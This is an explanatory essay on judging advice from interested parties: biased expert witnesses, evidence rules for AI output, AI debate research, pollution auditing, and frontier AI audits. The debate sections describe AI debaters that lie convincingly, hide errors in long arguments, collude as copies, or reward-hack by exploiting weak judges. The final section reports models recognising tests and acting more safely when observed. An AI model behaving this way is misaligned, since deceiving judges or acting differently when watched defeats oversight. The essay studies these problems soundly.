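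Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a prosecution expert would then score an offender higher than a defence expert about 73% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if the side made no difference. The gaps tended to be larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which left more to the expert's opinion, than on an instrument that mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions.

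The researchers later sent the experts their scores so they could see how they compared. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not recognise their own bias. Because these experts were not lying, a penalty for lying would not deter them.

In a real trial, the lawyers' choice of expert adds to the gap. Suppose honest experts' scores scatter around the right answer with a standard deviation of 1, and each side consults three experts and calls the most favourable. The two who testify will differ by about 1.7 standard deviations on average, although none of the six was biased. If both sides consult the same number of experts, a judge who takes the midpoint will still be about right. But if the prosecution can afford to consult ten experts and the defence only one, the midpoint will be off by almost 0.8 standard deviations on average, in the prosecution's favour.

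### How jurors choose between them

Jurors who can't follow a technical argument have to judge the experts some other way. In a 1996 experiment by Joel Cooper and colleagues, impressive credentials made an expert more persuasive to mock jurors only when the testimony was complicated. Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus found in 2000 that mock jurors distrusted highly paid experts who testified often. That distrust is sensible but of limited use, since both sides' experts are usually paid.

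In a 2008 study by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of the first expert's testimony, but by about as much when the research was sound as when it was flawed. The opposing expert should have made more difference when the research was flawed, because she could point out what was wrong with it. If real jurors do the same, a party with good science loses some credibility whenever its opponent hires anyone willing to disagree. The trials were simulated, though, and a real jury has longer to hear the evidence and can discuss it.

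### Screening the method

American judges can exclude an expert's testimony. For most of the twentieth century, many courts asked only whether scientists in the field generally accepted the expert's method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid. They could ask whether anyone had tested the theory, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often the technique gave wrong results, and whether the field accepted it.

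Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires expert testimony to help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The party that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all four requirements. The rule's text has stated this burden only since 2023. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been letting testimony in and leaving the jury to decide how much the four requirements mattered.

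The rule is a reasonable defence against junk science but a weak one against allegiance. Murrie's experts all used the same respected instruments, so a judge who looked only at the method would have had no reason to exclude either side's expert. The judge could still object that an expert had applied an instrument badly, but would need to know how to score it.

Many judges may not be equipped to screen expert evidence. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state judges for a study published in 2001. Most supported the gatekeeping role, but only about one in twenty could clearly explain what a scientific error rate was.

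### Neutral, joint and blinded experts

Under Rule 706, a federal judge can appoint the court's own expert. The parties may question her and still call experts of their own. Judges rarely use this power. In a survey the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about one in five judges had ever appointed an expert, and those who had said the outcome nearly always agreed with the expert's advice. If the appointed expert belongs to one camp in a scientific dispute, her opinion may settle the case even if she is wrong, and the jury may discount the party experts who could have shown her mistake.

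Australian courts often question rival experts together, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet beforehand and write down where they agree and disagree. At the hearing they sit side by side, answer the judge's questions and question each other. An expert may be more careful with a doubtful claim when a colleague who understands it is sitting next to her. Judges and experts who have tried it tend to like it, but their approval isn't evidence that it makes decisions more accurate. It may also favour whichever expert is more confident in conversation.

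The law professor Christopher Robertson has proposed a way to remove experts' allegiance while keeping the parties in charge. A litigant asks an intermediary for an opinion, and the intermediary picks a qualified expert and pays her to review the case without telling her which side asked. The litigant can then use the opinion in court or drop it. *Biased Advice* (Robertson 2010), which reports a separate experiment on advice to laypeople, found that nothing improved their decisions as much as having an unbiased adviser, but that they were poor judges of when they needed one.

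In 2012, Robertson and David Yokum showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. In some versions, one of the two was blinded. Jurors found the blinded expert more credible, and having one roughly doubled a side's odds of winning, which would raise a one-in-three chance to an even chance. Litigants might therefore choose blinding for selfish reasons, without a court ordering it.

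The experiment measured persuasion, not whether the verdicts were right. Murrie's results do suggest that blinding would improve the opinions themselves, since the two groups differed only in which side they thought had hired them. But a litigant who could buy five blinded opinions and show the jury only the best would bring back the selection problem, and the jurors would trust that opinion more than an ordinary one. The intermediary would therefore have to tell the court how many experts it had asked.

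### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on an AI system, because she has to show that the system is reliable. It may not cover a witness who knows nothing about the system and just reports its output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no rule of evidence squarely prevents.

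In August 2025, the federal rules committee published a draft Rule 707 to close a gap in the rules for machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. If such evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person, it would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes one of the committee's examples, an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor had missed something.

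Public comments on the draft were mixed. Trial lawyers complained that it might cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts it would require. According to Furman, some commenters saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

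The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and normally requires an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced its output. If nobody can explain this, the court should usually exclude the evidence, but in exceptional cases it could accept other proof, such as an expert's good validation studies or convincing tests that show a low error rate. The court would also ask whether the training data suited the case, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the opponent could get access to it.

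The committee did not publish this version for comment. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the committee wanted to hear from technology experts first, and that a panel in October had trouble saying how "AI-generated" output differs from that of ordinary software. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported on 3 November that officials were slowly moving towards shelving the project.

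### Questioning a model

According to the notes to the draft rule, a court can't cross-examine a machine, but judges could warn juries not to assume that its output is reliable. Bellin looks for an answer in the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements that someone made outside court. Furman's committee thought that rule probably didn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is to bring in the speaker for cross-examination.

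A lawyer with access to the model could still run it again with the sides reversed, much as the researchers changed who would benefit in the experiment with the chief executive's bonus. The lawyer could also blind the model by deleting any mention of who is asking, though this would be harder if the question itself revealed which answer the user wanted.

The main weakness of these tests is that some defendants can't run them, either because they can't afford an expert or because the company that makes their opponent's software won't license it to them. The judge may then assume that a defendant who doesn't respond has no answer, when he only lacked the means to find one.

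Forgery would do more damage, because unravelling only works with evidence that nobody can fake. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA*, a Mexican news report on the October meeting, quotes an OpenAI policy adviser who doubts that there will be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images. Only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had handled a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Furman's committee is holding a second draft rule in reserve. It would require a party that calls an item a deepfake to first produce evidence for the claim, and the other side would then have to show that the item is probably genuine.

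A witness who knowingly lies under oath also risks prosecution, although it is hard to prove that an expert didn't believe her own opinion. A chatbot doesn't face that risk, and it can mislead without lying, as some did when they recommended sponsored flights without saying who the sponsors were. An opponent is the natural remedy for such omissions because he gains by pointing them out.

Someone who asks a chatbot about his tooth usually doesn't hear from an opposing side. His dental insurer might provide one, since it saves money whenever he goes without a filling. If his own dentist and the insurer's both study the X-ray, his dentist has a reason to point out decay, and the insurer's has a reason to point out healthy enamel. Both can show him the spot they mean, but he still has to decide whether it is a shadow or a cavity.

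## Debate between AI advisers

The man with the X-ray could ask one chatbot to argue for the filling and another to argue against it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a more ambitious version, training two models to compete for the approval of a judge who knows less than either of them. Researchers have been developing this approach since.

### The debate game

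In a debate, two AI models receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a set limit, in which each tries to expose flaws in the other's case. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so over many debates both models should get better at winning. The developer can save the judge's time by training another model to predict the verdicts. People who later use the system don't have to read any debates, because the training is meant to produce answers that would stand up to the other model's criticism.

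In one of the paper's examples, two models advise a judge on where to go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The judge may prefer Bali, change his mind when the first model objects that his passport won't arrive in time, and return to Bali when the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. He hears a single line of argument, which each model has steered towards the other's weakest point, and misses most of what could be said about beaches and weather.

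The proposal rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best way to win, but if some lies are easier to defend than to expose, the same training will produce more convincing liars. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle which is the case.

### A long argument that ends in one check

Counting primes shows how a weak judge could settle a question he couldn't answer alone. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,000, and the judge has time to test only one number. The right answer is 168, but one model's answer is 169. It must then give a count for each half of the range, and it gives 95 up to 500 and 74 above. Its opponent replies that the second count should be 73. The first model must then split the upper half in the same way, and the opponent again picks the part with the false count.

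After about ten splits, only one number is left, perhaps 779. The first model has to claim that 779 is prime, and the opponent points out that it is 19 × 41. The judge has done only a few additions and one multiplication. If the first model had given the correct total, 168, and counted correctly at every split, its opponent would have had no false count to challenge.

Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge limited to short calculations can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes working out perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves.

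In their own, much simpler experiment, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of it. With random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the lying one had to name its false digit at the start, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the lying program could change its answer during the game.

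### Stories the judge couldn't read

By 2023, language models could argue in ordinary English, and researchers began testing debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the text. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one.

Researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as that judge. Most of the debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) were students from New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 replaced them in some sessions.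 *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only AI debaters. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Debaters and judges | Judge alone | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people, judged by people | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4, judged by people | not measured | 80% | 78% |
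| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo, judged by AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo, judged by people | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate brought no benefit with GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment, partly because GPT-4 was worse than people at misleading judges. Human advisers who had to defend a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, which left an opponent less to correct. In about half of the mistakes judges made with a single human adviser, they had failed to get crucial evidence from the adviser. In debates, by contrast, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in 46% of the judges' mistakes, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

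Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate when two models debated and less accurate when one model advised alone. The result is the best evidence from these experiments for the assumption behind debate, because greater persuasiveness helped the honest side more. But Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on the verified quotations, without which a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

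### When the judge has the same information

A patient can look at his own X-ray but lacks the skill to read it, so an experiment in which debaters pass on hidden facts does not closely match his problem. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate both when the judge lacks facts and when the judge lacks skill. Their nine tasks included mathematics, logic and difficult science questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

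Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a low standard, since the single adviser was wrong half the time by design. They also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though giving the judge the article helped more. On the text questions where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate gave weaker judges little or no benefit. It made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when that model judged debates between copies of itself.

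Real advisers usually recommend what they think is right, so Kenton and colleagues also tested debates in which the model defended the answer it would have chosen. That answer was correct 71 to 88% of the time, depending on the type of task. A judge who heard only this model tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers but also some of its right ones. On the reading tasks, they were more accurate overall without the opponent. Debate is therefore most useful to clients whose advisers are often wrong, but clients may not know whether this is true of their own adviser.

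### Mistakes that neither side can find

In the prime-number example, the opponent always knows which half contains the false count. Human debaters working on physics questions in 2020 found that an opponent cannot always locate the error. A dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps, and both sides might know it was wrong without being able to say where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

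If an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false, an opponent who must name the false step but can only guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, the judge may accept the conclusion because nobody has refuted it. Michael and colleagues saw little of this in their debates, but those were over questions about short stories, which rarely need such long arguments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake. One model, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. In the example, it could give every step a 99% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 37%, so the judge has good reason to doubt the conclusion. The prover can't easily object, because it doesn't know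 which step is false either. But a sound argument may look just as doubtful if the prover can't defend its steps one by one.

Another gap in the 2018 theory was that an honest debater might need an impossibly long calculation to defend a true answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a liar with vastly more computing power. Their proof, like the others, applies to an idealised judge.

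### Training models to debate

In most experiments, researchers have only instructed existing models to debate, although the original idea was to train them on the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models this way. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, the first replied, and an AI judge decided. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

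Debate seems to work less well as the gap in ability between debaters and judge grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues tested judges who already had opinions. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, and about half of their human judges started with a false belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question about the subject. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

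The rise in accuracy after debate is unlikely to be chance, but the judges who heard a debate had started well below 50%, so they had more errors to correct. They finished only a little above guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

Debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters for training because developers would probably use AI judges for most debates.

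AI judges sometimes settled on wrong answers after conferring. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold true beliefs and others to hold false ones, then put seven on a panel. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Mixing models seems to help, as variety does with second opinions.

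### Winning by rhetoric

Some evidence suggests that people can't spot a false argument without help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested AI models that argued without an opponent. When listeners were unsure, the models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. Listeners who were already confident of the truth were harder to persuade of a falsehood, but people who ask for advice are usually unsure.

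An opposing adviser may not be enough to protect a judge who responds to style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about detective stories. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as technical jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 3 to 14), whether or not that side was accusing the right person. The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked.

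That figure may overstate the danger in a real debate. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick and left its opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or the padding. They also kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge. But a model trained for years to win might find better tricks.

### Debate and the courtroom

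In a lawsuit, the two sides have opposed interests before either hires a lawyer. With two models, a developer has to create that opposition by scoring a win for one as a loss for the other. This should give each model a reason to look for evidence against the other, as paid advocates have. In most of the experiments, though, the models opposed each other only because they were told to argue for assigned answers, much as the patient asked his two chatbots to do. The 2018 proposal also differs from a trial because it lets the models choose their answers. Both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a bad case, as a lawyer might.

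A debate, like a trial, needs evidence that both sides can examine and neither can forge. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Two models can be more evenly matched than two litigants, because a developer can give both models the same documents and the same ability, while one litigant can often afford a better lawyer. The debates about stories could end with a quotation that anyone could read, and the one about primes with a multiplication, but a dispute over an X-ray may have no final step that a patient can check.

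A human witness may tell the truth because she fears prosecution. Debate training has the advantage of not needing an adviser with something to fear. When the judge catches an AI debater lying during training, the debater loses, and training then makes similar statements less likely, whether or not the model minds losing. But this works only on lies that the judge recognises, and a user who hears a false statement after training has ended can't impose the penalty himself.

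Finally, the two debaters may be copies of one model, unlike opposing experts in court, who are different people. Irving and colleagues recommend using copies because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. But the copies might cooperate to mislead the judge if they shared a goal that took priority over winning. Even without such a goal, neither copy is likely to challenge a mistake that both make.

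## Audits and checks that do not depend on motive

A patient can find out how reliable a chatbot is by testing it on X-rays whose answers dentists already know. If dentists have followed 200 patients for long enough to learn which of them needed fillings, anyone can show the chatbot the original X-rays and count its mistakes. The patient can then use the count to decide how far to trust the chatbot, whether its mistakes come from ignorance, a sponsor or an objective that nobody chose. The test can also reveal a mistake that two chatbots share, which the patient won't discover by listening to them debate.

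In the study of Swiss dentists, the researchers could check the dentists' advice because they already knew that the patient didn't need a filling. Auditors do something similar when they compare a sample of an expert's statements with the facts. But an auditor is also an adviser, and may have her own conflict of interest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor's firm. The regulator certified auditors and could bar those who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently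 not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an auditing reform with the regulator's help. They randomly split all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions into two halves and left one under the old system. For the other half, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

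Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been told this might happen. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit when re-measured | 56% | 62% |
| Just below the limit, according to the auditor | 37% | 18% |
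| Just below the limit when re-measured | 10% | 9% |

Under the old system, 29% of readings were false passes, and the reform reduced them by about 80%. Auditors' figures had clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention, but the real readings did not cluster there. Auditors also reported narrow passes for some very clean plants, probably because inventing a figure was cheaper than measuring.

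Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at the reformed plants. The reform therefore changed how the same firms behaved, and did not just attract more honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network, reports a 28% fall. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. Part of the overall fall comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

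The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of plants' readings within the limit hardly changed. Plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to have serious consequences for them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in under 10% of cases where a reading was slightly over the limit, but in over 70% where it was more than ten times the limit.

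The experiment could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some re-measurement. Without re-measurement, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned.

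In 2015, Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state. Polluting plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is now fixed and software picks the auditor, so the plants can't choose a lenient one.

### Ratings paid for by the company being rated

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top ratings to many bundles of mortgages and other loans that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies suggesting that the payments influenced the ratings, though honest misjudgement could explain some of them.

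Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged bundles of loans more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency that charged the companies and from one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

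In 2008, New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge upfront for their ratings. This weakened the link between the fee and a favourable rating, but a borrower could still take its next bond to a more generous agency. The market had only a few large agencies, each with a valuable reputation, which in theory favours honesty. Duflo and colleagues conclude from the recent American experience that these conditions are not enough to keep agencies honest without a regulator.

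### Grading the source and the report

A client can judge an adviser by her record, but any single piece of advice can be better or worse than her average. Intelligence services try to judge the source and the report separately. Under the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed in the Second World War and NATO uses today, an officer grades each source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and each report from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F means that the source's reliability can't be judged, and 6 means that the report's accuracy can't be.

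If an informant with an excellent record reports something that contradicts everything else the service knows, the report should be rated A5. A known liar's story should be rated E1 if several independent sources confirm it.

Officers rarely use such combinations. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe research from 1968 in which most grades matched, such as A1, B2 or C3. A 1978 study suggested that officers let the letter influence the number. Some matching is reasonable, because reliable sources tend to send true reports. In 2019, Irwin and Mandel proposed that B2 is popular because it makes a report look valuable without making the officer look overconfident.

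People who receive the grades also struggle to combine them. In 1975, Samet had US army captains use the same grades in two tasks, and about a third of their answers did not clearly agree between the tasks. In 2023, Mandel and colleagues found that analysts who rated the same item twice were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted.

The separate number matters most when a trusted source is wrong. If officers derive the number from the letter, a false report from an A source will probably get a good grade.

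### Scoring forecasts

Advisers who give probabilities can have a more exact record than a letter. Suppose a dentist thinks a mark on an X-ray has a 70% chance of becoming a cavity within a year. A common method gives her a penalty equal to the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the cavity appears and 0 if it doesn't.

| Her forecast | Charge if a cavity appears | Charge if none appears | Average charge she expects |
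|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A forecaster penalized by the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome (1 or 0) does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from uncertainty she can't remove, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. A scoring rule is called proper when an honest forecast gives the best expected score. Penalizing the plain gap instead of its square would not be proper, because a forecaster who believed 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%.

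Under the squared rule, the analyst who hid her evidence to protect her reputation would also have had a reason to report her real forecast. But the rule does little to deter small exaggerations. Overstating a probability by 20 points adds 0.04 to the penalty, while overstating it by 5 points adds only 0.0025, so even a small fee for each filling could outweigh the penalty. The score won't influence the dentist if she doesn't care about it, but her patients can still use it to see how accurate she has been.

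Intelligence services have tried measures besides accuracy. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, examines whether an analysis met professional standards, whether it was accurate and whether it made a difference to a decision, and finds none of these tests perfect. Accuracy is hard to judge partly because advice can change the outcome. If a warning helps the police prevent an attack, the forecast looks wrong. If a dentist fills a tooth because of a mark on it, nobody learns whether the mark would have become a cavity.

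### Why a good record may not cover a large question

A client can rely on an adviser's track record only if he learns how the advice turned out soon enough for it to be useful. He can check weather forecasts every day, but he may have to wait 30 years to find out whether his pension advice was good.

The adviser must also behave the same way on checked and unchecked cases. Gujarat's audit firms did not, so a client who looked only at their work under the reform would have trusted their other reports too much. Random, unannounced checks help because the adviser can't tell which cases will be checked. If an auditor faces a one-in-five chance of a check that would expose her, she can expect to lose by cheating when the penalty is more than five times her gain.

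Clients often start with small questions and trust an adviser with larger ones if she does well. If 300 randomly chosen answers are all correct, a client can be about 95% confident that the adviser's error rate on questions of that kind is below 1%. But that figure doesn't apply to questions where she has much more to gain.

A broker who earns $2,000 a year from a client and expects to keep him for 20 years won't risk that $40,000 to make an extra $500, but she might for $100,000. Until she gets such a chance, her selfishness gives her a reason to advise him well. If 5% of brokers are like this, the other 95% are loyal, and both kinds do equally well on small questions, then after 1,000 good answers the chance that the client has picked a disloyal broker is still 5%. The record helps him avoid incompetent brokers, but he can't use it to tell loyal brokers from those who would betray him for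 a large enough payoff.

An investigator could learn more by staging a large case, such as sending in an undercover client with a fortune to invest, as long as the broker believes the client is real.

### Who checks AI models

AI companies already let some outsiders test their models, but mostly for dangers other than bad advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of such testing in January 2026. Evaluators included non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They mainly measured whether a model could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, and whether it tended to deceive people, so a chatbot could do well on all these tests and still give bad advice. Evaluators usually sent the model questions and read its answers, with little access to how the company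 had trained it. They rarely had more than a few weeks and sometimes had only days.

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund this work. The companies take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms, so an evaluator may worry that publishing an embarrassing result will cut off its access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues want stronger audits and discuss making insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy pay for them. They don't recommend any of these options yet, because there is little evidence on how well the options work apart from a few studies such as the Gujarat experiment. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a stake in demand for audits, but their concern about who pays applies to those organisations too.

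Results can also go out of date quickly. A company may update a model without giving evaluators early access, and some companies have changed a model during an evaluation.

In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require audits of large developers of the most advanced AI. From 2028, each developer will need a yearly independent audit of whether it has met its obligations under the law and whether its internal controls are adequate, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had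 not.

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires and pays its own auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other, and that the payment can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, as auditors in Gujarat did before the reform. DLA Piper (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports, which would make it harder for officials to spot a lenient audit.

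The audit also covers the company's compliance, not the quality of its chatbot's advice. A company could follow every safety procedure in its own plan while its chatbot favoured a sponsor.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing the advice directly would be more useful to a client, but only if the model treats the test like a real conversation. Evidence is growing that models can often tell the difference. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test, the older one, Opus 4.5, identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. But the newer model mentioned unprompted that it was in a test only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the older one, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). An evaluator who relied on these unprompted remarks would have thought that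 awareness was falling.

Researchers have also looked for this awareness inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, it would identify the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That doesn't prove the models understood they were being tested, since the two kinds of prompt may differ in style or subject.

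Recognising a test sometimes changes how a model behaves. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. Other research has found that models which mention a test often behave more safely. A good test result may therefore overstate how well a model advises real users, by an unknown amount.

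Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or check real conversations afterwards, much as the engineering colleges re-measured pollution after the auditors had left. A company could give independent dentists a random sample of its chatbot's dental conversations, with the users' consent. Because the advice was given to real users, there would be no staged test for the model to detect. The dentists would still have to find out which teeth had needed fillings, and the sample would probably contain very few of the rare questions on which bad advice does the most harm.
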